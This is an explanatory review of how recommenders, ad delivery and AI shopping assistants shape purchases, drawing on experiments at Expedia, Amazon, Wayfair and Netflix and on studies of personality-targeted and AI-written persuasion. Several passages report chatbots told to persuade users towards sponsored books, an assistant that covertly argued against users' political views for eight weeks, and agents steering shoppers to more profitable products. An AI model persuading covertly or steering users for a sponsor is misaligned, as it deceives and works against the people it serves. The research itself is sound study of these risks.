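# How AI systems influence what people do and buy, and the stereotypes they can reinforce

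## Background: the systems, who pays for them, and the terms

Software that learns from data now picks many of the products people see when they shop. It ranks the results on a shop's website and selects the advertisements in a social network's feed, and more recently it has begun to advise people in conversation on what to buy. Researchers in computer science, economics, psychology and law study how much these systems influence people's choices, and whether the systems treat people according to stereotypes about sex, race or age.

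The systems differ in what they predict and who pays for them, as a single purchase can illustrate. A woman who runs about twenty kilometres a week needs new running shoes. She has wide feet and wants to spend less than $120.

### A recommender, an advertisement and an assistant

A shopper types "running shoes" into an online shop that may stock several thousand pairs, and a recommender chooses which twenty she sees first. A recommender is a system that selects and orders the items a person sees by predicting what that person will click, buy or watch. It uses her search, the pages she has opened, her past orders and returns, and the same records for the shop's other customers. Their records help because the shop has little data about her alone. If people who bought the same rain jacket as she did went on to buy a certain shoe, that shoe moves up her list. The system estimates the probability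 that she will click or buy each candidate pair, and sorts the page largely by those estimates. She pays for the shoes. On a marketplace, the seller also pays the platform a commission, and may pay an additional fee to have a pair appear near the top as a sponsored product.

Suppose a woman looks at running shoes in an online shop, buys nothing, and an hour later sees an ad for running shoes on a social network. The brand has given the network a picture, a budget and a description of the audience it wants, such as women aged 25 to 45 who like running. Millions of people fit that description, but the budget covers only a fraction of them, so the network chooses which of them see the ad. This choice is called ad delivery. The network knows what she has watched and liked, and often the shop has also told it that she looked at shoes. It uses this to predict how likely she is to click or buy,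 then auctions the empty space in her feed, typically multiplying each advertiser's bid by that probability. If one brand offers $40 per sale and the network estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that she will buy from it, showing her its ad is worth 4 cents. If a rival offers only $20 but she is three times as likely to buy its shoes, its ad is worth 6 cents and wins. The advertiser pays the network, which doesn't charge her directly.

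Still undecided, she asks an assistant, a chatbot that answers questions and suggests products. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next in a text. She may type that her knee is sore and money is tight this month, as well as her shoe size. The software may add notes from earlier conversations, product pages it has just looked up, and standing instructions from the operator, the company that deploys the assistant. The model uses all of this to predict a reply, fragment by fragment. She gets a paragraph that names two or three pairs and gives reasons for them, instead of a page of twenty like the one the shop gave her.

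A shopper can also let the software place the order. It then acts as a shopping agent, an assistant that compares or buys products for someone. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026), published in Fortune, lists the tools that large technology companies have released for this. Meta's tool prepares purchases for the user to approve, and OpenAI's lets eligible users pay through an agent.

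Who pays for the assistant's answers is less settled. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI figures that give ChatGPT more than 900 million weekly users and a little over 50 million paying subscribers. So about one user in eighteen pays, and the service is expensive to run. Advertising is the obvious way to cover the rest of the cost, and companies have begun to try it.

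Xu and colleagues, whose team includes a researcher at the Chinese shopping company Alibaba, propose one way to place ads in an assistant's answers. The assistant first writes an answer without ads, and an ad could go in any gap between its passages. Advertisers have already submitted finished ads and bid on broad subjects, such as hotels, airlines and food, which the paper calls genres. For each gap, the platform estimates the probability that each genre fits the surrounding text. To calculate an ad's value in that gap, it multiplies the advertiser's bid for each genre by that genre's probability and adds up the results. If a passage about cushioning is 70% likely to be about footwear and 20% likely to be about fitness, and a brand bids $2 for footwear and 50 cents for fitness, its ad has a value there of $1.40 plus 10 cents, or $1.50.

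An auction then decides which advertiser gets the gap. Each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it won, which for a single gap is the second-highest value. Under that rule, an advertiser gains nothing by bidding more or less than an ad is worth to it. This is only nearly true here, because genres are a coarse guide to what a reader wants. The advertiser never sees the runner's conversation. Her answer also stays as the model wrote it, and the ad appears in a separate block that the platform can check beforehand and label. Other researchers have proposed letting advertisers bid while the model is still writing, so that the promotion becomes part of the sentence. Xu and colleagues object that readers have trouble recognising such ads, and that the model may invent claims about the product.

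### Where the interests part

Much of the time, the shopper, the seller and the platform want compatible things. A runner won't return shoes that fit, and will ask for advice again if it was good the first time. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's consumer and competition regulator, set out how AI agents could benefit consumers. Comparing tariffs, switching providers and looking for a fair price all take time and concentration, and households short of both tend to get worse deals. An agent that did this work in the background could help them most.

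Conflicts of interest arise when two products are close in appeal and one earns somebody more. Suppose the shop's recommender gives the runner a 5% chance of buying shoe A, on which the shop makes $6, and a 4% chance of buying shoe B, on which it makes $10. Sorting by what she is likely to choose puts A first, while sorting by expected profit puts B first, at 40 cents against 30 for A. She can't tell from the page which rule the shop uses. The shop need not wish her any harm, and B may be a decent shoe, but across millions of visits, sorting by profit moves many people towards products they would have ranked lower.

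In *Agentic AI and consumers*, the regulator warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". Companies could steer people to products that are more profitable but less suitable, possibly at higher prices. The regulator presents this as a forecast of risk. It adds that finer personalisation would make the steering harder to see, which seems right, because customers who each get a different page have no standard page to compare theirs with.

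The conflict can be built into the design goal. Xu and colleagues set out to maximise "social welfare", which they define as the benefit to advertisers plus the benefit to the platform. The reader's benefit isn't included in that total, but her interests are considered through side conditions such as clear labelling, privacy and ads that suit the surrounding passage. In April 2025, the researchers asked 48 people about advertising in chatbot answers. Although the sample was tiny, the responses were lopsided, with 65% calling it unacceptable and 4% acceptable.

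Advertising can also be harder for a shopper to avoid in a chat than on a results page. On a results page she can scroll past sponsored products or install an ad blocker, although many people fail to recognise advertisements even there. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that in a chat the same model answers her question, picks the products and writes the argument for buying them. She may therefore have no separate advertisement to skip.

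### Personalisation, steering, manipulation, stereotype

Personalisation means changing what a person sees, hears or pays based on data about them. For example, a shop that remembers a runner has wide feet can usefully hide narrow shoes from her. A shop that sends a discount code only to customers who tend to abandon their baskets is also personalising. A person's profile is the data and guesses a system holds about them. The guesses may cover things the person never disclosed, such as their age, race or current mood.

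Steering means moving people's choices, by any means, towards an option that the system or its sponsor favours, such as by putting a sponsored shoe first. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing, since a shop can steer openly. A shop can also steer without personalisation, by putting the same shoe first for everybody. The usual remedy is disclosure, which means telling people that an item is paid for, or that a price or message is personalised.

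Calling influence "manipulation" implies that it is wrong, but philosophers and lawyers disagree about the definition. Some define it as hidden influence, others as influence that exploits a weakness. Here it means influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement rather than informing it. If the assistant tells the runner that only two pairs are left when the warehouse is full, it is using false urgency to make the sale. An interface built to push people into choices they would not otherwise make is called a deceptive design, or dark pattern, and false urgency is a standard example.

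A stereotype is a generalisation about a group that a person or system applies to someone because she belongs to that group. If the assistant infers from the runner's name that she is a woman and offers her pastel shoes for beginners, it is using her sex rather than the twenty kilometres she runs each week. Even if most women who ask are new to running, the generalisation would be a poor guide to her. In practice, stereotyping is hard to separate from ordinary personalisation, because recommenders fill gaps in a person's record with the behaviour of similar people, and that similarity can correlate with sex or race even when nobody has entered either.

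### How many people shop with AI

Estimates of AI use differ widely, in part because surveys ask about different things. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February, reports that about half of American adults use chatbots and about four in ten use them to search for information. Shopping was not among the uses reported. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 45% of US consumers research and compare products with generative AI, and that roughly 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025.

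Sataua reported a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for their 2026 holiday shopping, up from 49% a year earlier. Only 17% planned to use it to compare prices or deals. Yet the software company Adobe counted 91% more visits to US retail sites from AI services on Cyber Monday 2026 than on the same day in 2025 (*U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online*, 2026).

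These findings can both be true. The bank asked about plans for seasonal gift shopping, and many of those who didn't intend to use AI said it makes giving impersonal, an objection that doesn't apply to shopping for oneself. Adobe counted clicks on links, so a smaller number of keen users could produce the rise. Its figure is also a growth rate, so the number of clicks could still be small after nearly doubling.

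### How researchers measure influence

Adobe also found that visits from AI services ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits. If 3 in every 100 other visits end in a purchase, 72% more is about 5 in 100. That is a difference of about two percentage points, the unit for subtracting one percentage from another. The difference in percentage points is usually the safer figure to remember, because a large relative increase can be small in absolute terms when the starting rate is low.

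Adobe's comparison also cannot show that assistants make people buy. Someone who clicks through to a shop after spending ten minutes asking a chatbot about cushioning was probably close to buying already. To separate a system's effect from differences in who uses it, researchers run randomised experiments, which assign people to systems at random so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

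Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 regular readers of e-books each pick a title from a real Kindle catalogue to receive afterwards. They randomly assigned people to an ordinary search page or a chatbot. They also marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better than the others, and a reader choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time. Among readers using a search page that moved sponsored books towards the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to persuade.

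The gap is 38.8 percentage points, but those two groups differed in both the interface and the sales talk. In another group, the chatbot put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 26.8% of readers chose one. Most of the gap, 34.4 points, therefore came from the instruction to persuade.

That result shows what the models could do when researchers told them to push certain books on people who were not spending their own money. A shopper with $120 at stake may be harder to persuade. No laboratory experiment can show whether any company gives its assistant such an instruction.

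To study how a deployed system behaves in practice, researchers audit it by feeding test inputs into the service the public uses and recording the outputs. They might open two accounts that differ only in the owner's sex, search for running shoes on both and compare the lists. A skew is a difference between groups in who sees an ad or an item, and its size is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. If 60% of the people who see an ad for running shoes are men, the ad is skewed relative to an even split, but not relative to an advertiser's audience that is also 60% men.

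Outside auditors can see what a system produces but seldom why, because, as Salvi and colleagues note, the company keeps the system's objectives, constraints and logs to itself. An audit of outputs alone also can't show whether the system changed what anyone bought. This is the main uncertainty about recommenders. Online shops have openly used them since the 1990s, but it is hard to work out what their customers would have bought without them.

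## How ranking and recommendation change what people buy

Wayfair, an American online furniture retailer, lists more than 30,000 dining chairs and shows 48 to 96 of them on a page. Its recommender chooses which ones to show through a series of steps that most large shops use.

The first step quickly cuts the catalogue to a manageable set of candidates, typically with rough rules. The software drops chairs that are out of stock or don't match the search, and keeps those that similar shoppers bought or that resemble what the shopper has opened before. A slower, more accurate model then predicts how likely the shopper is to click or buy each candidate. According to Korganbekova and Zuber's *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (2024), Wayfair bases these predictions on the shopper's own clicks, basket additions and purchases in the category, and on which products other people click or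 buy together. Someone who clicked only blue chairs on Monday sees blue chairs near the top on Thursday. A first-time visitor has no record, so she gets the bestseller list.

Next the recommender turns its predictions into a score and sorts by it. With the runner's two shoes, purchase probability alone put A first (5% against 4%), and multiplying it by the margin, the profit on a sale, put B first ($10 against $6). But a shop that wants its customers back may also count the future business a sale brings:

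score = probability of purchase × (margin + value of future business)

If a sale brings $5 of future business, B still leads, by 60 cents to 55. At $10 the shoes tie at 80 cents, and at $15 A leads by $1.05 to $1.00. So a shop that cares only about profit could rank either shoe first, depending on how far ahead it counts profits.

Wayfair typically fills the first 72 places in its display, a page and a half, with personalised results. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Netflix, one algorithm chooses and orders the rows of the home page while others order the titles within each row.

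Finally, the system logs what people did with the page and uses the log as training data for later predictions. An item that rarely appears gathers few responses, so the system has little chance to correct a low estimate of its appeal. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) documents this feedback on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the company raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities urged people to go to bed, for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. The researchers think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content and that, once updated with their responses to the campaign, it kept showing them more. Promoting a high-margin chair for a week might have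 a similar lasting effect on a shop's rankings, although this experiment covered free videos and not purchases.

### What a place in the list does

Products near the top of a page sell better, but this may be partly because a competent recommender puts the products people want there. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) separated the effect of position from the effect of people's preferences, using data on 166,036 searches on the travel site Expedia. Over eight months, the site had shown some people its usual ranking of hotels and others a list in random order.

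When hotels were listed in random order, those nearer the top got more clicks, but position made no difference to whether people booked a hotel once they had clicked on it. Position still affects sales, because people rarely book a hotel they haven't clicked on. Suppose 10% of searchers click on the first hotel, 4% click on the tenth, and one in twenty of those who click on either then books it. The first hotel gets five bookings per thousand searchers and the tenth gets two, even if the hotels are equally good.

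In Expedia's usual ranking, by contrast, hotels placed higher were also more likely to be booked once clicked. Ursu attributes this to their relevance to the people searching. An analyst with data from only the usual ranking would attribute to position sales that were due to the hotel itself. Ursu estimated the average effect of one position at $2.64, while earlier estimates without randomised lists ran as high as $35.

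People might also click on high-ranked hotels because they take a high rank as a sign of quality. Expedia sometimes inserted an advertisement for an unnamed discounted hotel, which pushed the hotels below it further down the page. Those hotels lost clicks although their quality hadn't changed. This suggests that position matters mainly because looking further takes effort, which fits the small effect of moving sponsored titles up the search page in the e-book experiment.

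The hotel result may not apply to everything people buy. Hotel guests spend well over a hundred dollars and can study photographs and reviews before they pay, so they often catch bad suggestions. Someone who adds batteries to a basket straight from the results page has less chance to catch one.

### Purchases that would have happened anyway

Companies often measure a recommender by counting the purchases that follow a click on a recommendation. If a shop counts 1,000 such purchases, but 750 of the buyers would have found and bought the same product through search, the recommender caused only 250 purchases. The shop's count is then four times the true effect. The recommender may still have saved the other 750 buyers some time.

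This method overcounts the effect of recommendations because shops recommend things people are already likely to want. People looking at gloves are shown hats because they tend to want hats, and many of them would have searched for one anyway. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) give this example in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, then try to measure the overcount on Amazon using nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people who had agreed to share them through a browser toolbar. About 30% of visits to product pages came from recommendations.

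The researchers could not switch off Amazon's recommendations, so they looked for naturally occurring events that could serve as a similar test. Sometimes a product's page suddenly received at least five times its usual traffic, while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stayed almost flat. The flat direct traffic suggests that general interest in the recommended products hadn't changed, so the recommendation probably caused any additional clicks on them during the surge.

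Suppose a book's page normally gets 100 visits a week, and 12 of those visitors click a recommendation. One day it gets 1,000 extra visits, and recommendation clicks rise by 30. The causal click rate is 30 in 1,000, or 3%. At that rate, the recommendation causes 3 of the 12 clicks in a normal week, or 25%. Sharma and colleagues found similar figures across more than 4,000 products, with a causal rate near 3% and about 25% of recommendation clicks caused by the recommendation. If that share holds for all recommendation traffic, the recommender causes roughly 8% of page visits, rather than the 30% that come through recommendation clicks.

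The study measured page views, not purchases, because the researchers couldn't identify visits to Amazon's encrypted checkout pages. It covered only the "Customers who bought this also bought" lists, which were the same for every visitor, and e-books were over-represented among the products with sudden rushes of visitors. Sharma and colleagues regard 25% as an upper bound because shoppers would search harder if all recommendations vanished. But they acknowledge that requiring flat direct traffic favoured products with less interesting recommendations, which lowers the estimate. The best support comes from a randomised test they cite, in which a Latin American shopping site withheld recommendations from some of its 600,000 users for a month. Users who received recommendations viewed 5 to 9% more pages than those who didn't.

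Recommenders have improved since then. Aridor and colleagues report that recommendations are the source of about 80% of viewing hours on Netflix. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model of two million users to estimate that engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix filled the home page with random titles instead. It would fall by 12% with a page of popular titles, and by only 4% with the type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier. Removing recommendations altogether might reduce engagement by more than 16%, since a random page still puts titles in front of people. But the gap between 80% and 16% again reflects the difference between viewing that follows a recommendation and viewing caused by one.

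In the same model, a person who is recommended a title is more likely to watch it than an average user who isn't. Prior taste accounts for 51% of the difference, exposure (the lift a recommendation would give any title with any viewer) for 7%, and targeting (picking the people whom a recommendation moves most) for 42%. Under the older algorithm, exposure and targeting mattered about equally. These shares aren't directly comparable with the Amazon figure, which concerns clicks, but they suggest that newer systems are better at finding people who would not have chosen a title without the recommendation.

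Further improvements to a recommender add little viewing per person. In an experiment with more than 8.5 million subscribers in early 2025, Aridor and colleagues compared a frozen version of Netflix's recommender with one that received all the updates of the next 60 days. The updates raised viewing hours by 0.37%, or about 13 seconds a day for a subscriber who watches an hour a day. Across the whole service, which people watch for some 97 billion hours in half a year, the same increase would add about 360 million hours.

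### Stars that move the price

A product's ranking affects whether people look at it, and the predicted rating shown beside it can change what they think of it. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments, two of them with television programmes, in which people's own ratings shifted towards the predicted ratings they had seen. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to move towards a number they have just seen.

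*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* describes three experiments that measured how much people would pay for digital songs, rather than how much they said they liked them. In the first, the researchers assigned star ratings at random but presented them as personalised recommendations, so the stars held no information about whether the listener would enjoy the song. According to a summary by the University of Minnesota's Carlson School, each additional star raised the amount people would pay by 10 to 15%. At that rate, someone who would pay $1.00 for a song with two stars would pay between $1.21 and $1.32 for it with four.

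The listeners may have been acting reasonably, since someone who believes the stars predict her taste has good reason to pay more for a four-star song, just as she would act on a friend's tip. But she responds the same way when the stars are wrong, and a seller could profit from inflating them. Songs are also a favourable case for the effect, because their value is a matter of taste and a mistake costs about a dollar. It is unclear how far the result extends to a purchase like a sofa. If people's ratings also drift towards the recommender's predictions, the recorded ratings will make those predictions look more accurate than they were.

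### Bestsellers, obscure products and the middle

Researchers have studied for two decades whether recommenders concentrate sales on a few hits or spread them over many products. Recommenders may concentrate sales because they have more data on popular products. A chair with 10,000 buyers has been bought with many other products, so it can be suggested on many pages, while a chair with twelve buyers appears on almost none. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) used a mathematical model and simulations to show that common recommender designs could make popular products even more popular.

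Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, tested collaborative filters at a large North American retailer, with more than 1.1 million users and 82,290 products. These systems produce the lists of what other customers also bought. Sales were less diverse with recommendations than without them, and filters that used purchase records had a larger effect than those that used page views. Individual shoppers could still end up with more varied baskets while overall diversity fell, because the lists led many of them to the same unfamiliar products.

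In the 2025 Netflix experiment, by contrast, the updated recommender moved viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles and towards those between the top 5% and the bottom half. A standard index of concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for what people played. The bottom half of the catalogue hardly gained. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender suggests a hit when it can't predict someone's taste well. A better algorithm needs less data to find a good match, so it can recommend moderately popular titles in place of hits, but obscure titles still have too few viewers to learn from.

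At Wayfair, personalised rankings led people to buy products that had earned about 6% less in the past than those bought from a bestseller list. Sellers with below-median revenue earned 20% more, and moderately distinctive products gained most from personalisation. Korganbekova and Zuber suggest that people with very unusual tastes already find what they want by searching for it in specific terms.

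Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their different baselines. Lee and Hosanagar compared recommendations with none, so their control group found products unaided. Wayfair's control group saw the bestsellers, and almost any personalised list will spread sales more widely than a bestseller list. Netflix compared a good recommender with a slightly better one. All three results can be true, because recommendations may concentrate sales more than unaided search does, but less so as the technology improves. The old "also bought" lists were cruder than anything Netflix runs today.

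### What shoppers gain

The same Wayfair experiment provides some of the best evidence that personalised rankings help the people who use them. It ran from January 2020 to December 2021 with 9 million consumers. Among those looking for dining chairs, the odds of a purchase were 1.4% higher with personalised rankings than with the bestseller list, and revenue was 2.1% higher. People who had bought a chair were also somewhat more likely to buy again in the following months, which they would be unlikely to do if the first purchase had disappointed them.

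Korganbekova and Zuber, one of whom worked at Wayfair, also report that people were 10% less likely to return a product that the ranking had personalised for them. Personalisation may not explain the whole difference, because the experiment assigned people to a type of ranking at random but let them choose whether to buy a personalised product or one from further down the list. The two kinds of purchase may differ in other ways.

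Buyers in the personalised group paid prices about 0.5% higher, but Korganbekova and Zuber found no significant difference in the profit Wayfair made on them. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024) also used data from a randomised experiment, at a retailer that Zielnicki and colleagues identify as Wayfair. They used the rankings to infer what the algorithm was optimising for. It put some weight on profitability, but consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to people and what they pay, still rose substantially compared with the bestseller list.

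Those findings are compatible if the weight on profit was small. But a bestseller list is an easy standard to beat. A shopper can gain from personalisation and still lose something because the ranking score includes profit margin. Measuring that loss requires a comparison with a personalised ranking that ignores margin.

Models based on Expedia's data come closer to such a comparison. Ursu estimated that ordering hotels by their expected value to the guest would nearly double consumers' benefit, adding $28.69 on average, with at least 40% of the gain coming from easier searching. Bookings would rise by at least 2.55% and Expedia's revenue by up to 4.59%. Compiani (2023) and co-authors find that the two goals conflict. To maximise short-run revenue, a platform should favour high-margin products, while to help consumers it should promote products that are much better than they look on the results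 page, which the published version, *Online Search and Optimal Product Rankings*, calls "diamonds in the rough". Yet the ranking they propose beats Expedia's own on both revenue and consumer benefit. Once a platform has made such improvements, further revenue gains may well come at guests' expense.

*Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) shows mathematically that when supply is limited, a public ranking by quality cannot raise people's average benefit. If a fine hotel has twenty rooms, sending everybody there changes who gets the rooms but doesn't create more good ones. Personalised recommendations can raise the average benefit by sending a guest who wants quiet to one hotel and a guest who wants nightlife to another. This benefit is larger when people's tastes differ more.

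Higher prices could offset some of the gain from personalized rankings. *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* models sellers that let software set their prices. When all shoppers see the same ranking, a price cut can move a product up everyone's list. When each list follows personal taste, a price cut improves a product's position less. This weakens the incentive to cut prices, so prices may rise. An experiment that assigns shoppers to two kinds of ranking in the same shop would miss this effect, because both groups face the same prices.

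The benefit also depends on how much browsing history the shop keeps. Korganbekova and Zuber retrained Wayfair's algorithm on only the last seven days of each person's browsing, to imitate Apple's Safari browser, which deletes tracking files after a week of inactivity. Prediction accuracy fell by nearly half. In their simulations, the average benefit to a consumer dropped from $25 to $20, and consumers who care most about price and find searching hardest lost the most.

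## How personal profiles are used to target messages and set prices

The clicks that help Wayfair rank chairs for a shopper can also help a seller guess things about her, such as how outgoing she is or how much she would pay. The seller can use those guesses to decide whom to contact, how to word the message, and what price or discount to offer.

### How behaviour becomes a profile

To infer a trait from behaviour, a company first needs data on both from the same people. The myPersonality app collected such data on Facebook between 2007 and 2012. It gave people a personality test, showed them the results and encouraged them to share their profiles, including their Likes (the pages and subjects they had marked as interesting). Researchers could then calculate the average extraversion of Lady Gaga fans who had taken the test, and use it to guess the extraversion of fans who had not.

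An algorithm can learn a lot about someone's personality by combining many Facebook Likes, even though each one is weak evidence. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* cites a finding that an algorithm with 300 Likes can judge someone's personality more accurately than their spouse can. Such guesses go out of date because the meaning of a Like changes. Liking *Game of Thrones* might have suggested introversion when the series began in 2011, but very little once the show was widely popular.

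An advertiser can use such guesses without seeing anyone's data. Facebook let advertisers aim ads at people associated with particular Likes, so a company could pick Likes typical of introverts and let Facebook find the audience. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) point out in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* that anyone who follows the link in such an ad reveals to the advertiser that she is probably introverted, with no way of knowing that she has done so.

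### Ads matched to personality

The same researchers used this method to test whether ads sell more when their wording and pictures suit the viewer's personality. In the largest of three experiments, they advertised a British beauty retailer to women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five ads for extraverts and five for introverts, and the researchers showed both kinds to an extraverted audience and an introverted one.

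The campaign reached 3.1 million people and produced 390 purchases. Matched ads led to about 15 purchases per 100,000 people reached, 54% more than the roughly 10 from mismatched ads, although people clicked on both equally often. Matching was very unlikely to affect any one viewer, but it saved the advertiser money. Each purchase cost about £8 in advertising when the ad matched and £10 to £16 when it didn't.

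The profiles behind this result were crude, since the researchers used only one Like per person. Fans of the extraverted Likes scored on average 0.54 standard deviations above the mean for extraversion, and fans of the introverted ones scored only 0.20 below it. If the scores follow a bell curve, a woman picked at random from the extraverted audience would be more extraverted than one picked from the introverted audience only about 70% of the time. Better profiles might therefore produce larger effects. But the experiment compared matched ads with mismatched ones, and an ordinary ad aimed at everybody might have done better than a mismatched one. The gain from personalisation would then be smaller than 54%.

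The results of the other two experiments were less clear. One advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness, the preference for novelty over convention. Among people low in openness, 0.96% installed the app after seeing the matching ad and 0.41% after the mismatched one. People high in openness installed it at about the same rate whichever ad they saw. In the third experiment, the researchers replaced "Ready? FIRE!" with "Phew! Hard day?" in an ad for a puzzle game whose existing audience was introverted. Installs rose from 0.32% to 0.37% of the people reached. The new line may simply have been better, though the researchers argue that this can't fully explain the increase.

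Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson, who study online experiments and advertising, raised a more basic objection in 2018. Facebook doesn't assign viewers to ads at random, because its ad delivery favours people who are most likely to respond. If an ad full of dancing women gets its first clicks from people who buy make-up every week, Facebook may show it to more such people, who would have bought more make-up whichever ad they saw.

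In a published reply, Matz and colleagues said Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. Showing each ad to both audiences offers some protection, because an ad that was better in general, or that reached keener buyers in general, should have done better with both. The result also held after they controlled for age. But Facebook searches separately for each combination of ad and audience, so it could still have found keener buyers specifically where the two matched, and controlling for age wouldn't remove that difference.

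Advertisers still face this problem. *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (American Marketing Association, 2025) presents research, including a field test, which found that a platform's own comparison of two ads may not support the causal conclusions a randomised experiment would. The 2017 results make it plausible that matching helps, but the 54% mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of who saw the ad.

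### What personal data adds to a message

Until recently, a company that wanted a hundred versions of an ad had to pay people to write them. Language models can now write the additional versions at almost no cost. They also make research easier, because an experimenter can generate a message for each participant and randomly assign people to the personalised or generic version.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested personality-targeted ads on 297 people who had taken a personality test six to nine months earlier. For each person, the researchers picked the most extreme of three traits and asked ChatGPT to write two ads for someone high or low in that trait, one for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike sneakers. A person low in conscientiousness, for example, read that in Rome she could sleep in and forget about schedules.

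People who first saw a personalised Rome ad said they would spend $117 more on the trip than those who first saw a generic one. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both versions, the difference was $58. For the sneakers, the corresponding differences were about $5 and $2, and neither was statistically significant. A holiday may give a writer more to personalise than a shoe does. However, nobody in the study had to pay. The personalised Rome ads printed in the paper are also all longer than the generic one, so the added detail may account for some of the effect.

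The same paper found weaker results for iPhone ads in a stricter test. When people rated several ads, those who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion would pay $33 more for the phone in the ad aimed at extraverts. When each person saw only one ad, people still found an ad that matched their personality more persuasive, but it made no significant difference to what they would pay.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, each with about 650 people, who read six charity appeals and decided how much of a real ten-cent bonus to give away. Some appeals suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some suited a person with the opposite traits. Personalisation helped in the second experiment but not in the first, where the clearer effect was that appeals written for the wrong kind of person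 did worse. This matters for the beauty ads too, because comparing matched with mismatched messages can make the harm from a mismatch look like a benefit of personalisation. It also means that a seller with an inaccurate profile may do better to ignore it.

The most precise measurement of how personal information affects persuasion comes from politics. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about a political issue. In some conversations, the model had information about the person, such as their initial opinion and their reasons for it. In others, the researchers had also trained the model on such information, together with nine facts like age, sex and party. They measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale.

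| Change to the model | Additional movement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving it personal data, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Developer's later training of the same model (two versions of GPT-4o) | 3.50 |

A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, and personal data added about a twentieth to that effect. No method of personalisation added more than one point in any of the experiments. For these methods and this kind of data, the estimate is precise enough to rule out both zero effect and a large one.

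Studies disagree about how much personal data adds to a model's persuasiveness. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a model that knew basic demographic facts about its opponent was more persuasive in debate than human debaters. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts that result with large studies in which personal data added little to a strong generic prompt. The results may differ partly because the first study compared the model with human debaters, while the large studies compared it with the same model without the data.

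Personalised wording can help only if people respond differently to the same words, and often they may not. If the same argument persuades a 30-year-old woman and a 60-year-old man, knowing their age and sex doesn't help tailor the message. People also volunteer much of the relevant information in conversation. Once a runner has typed that she has wide feet and a sore knee, her personality score probably adds little.

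Two studies also suggest that sellers can gain a good deal from AI without using personal data, though neither isolates the value of that data. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that people preferred AI-written and human-written ads about equally when both were tailored to their personality. When the ads instead used general sales techniques, such as appeals to authority or to what other people choose, 59.1% preferred the AI-written version. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of AI on sales at a large international online retailer. These ranged from nothing detectable in advertising to a 16.3% increase from a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase, compared with offering shoppers no live help.

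A profile might become more powerful the longer someone uses a chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it had information about them. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information, which could matter to a company that wants more data.

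Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people an AI assistant for everyday use. It could draw on preferences carried over from the AI they already had. For some people, the assistant quietly argued against their view of universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The subject never came up for 40% of the people in the quiet group. A shopping assistant wouldn't have that problem, because shoppers raise the subject themselves.

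On this evidence, personal data adds little to a message that is already well written. The largest measured gain in what people said they would spend was for one holiday, and no large randomised experiment has isolated the gain in actual purchases. The Wayfair and Netflix results suggest that data is worth more when it helps a seller choose which product to offer. It can also be worth a lot in setting the price.

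### How a seller sets a personal price

A customer's willingness to pay is the most she would pay for something. A seller can't observe it directly, and asking is unreliable because customers have a reason to name a low figure. Instead, the seller can vary the price at random, record who buys, and use a statistical model to estimate how the chance of a purchase changes with price for different kinds of customer.

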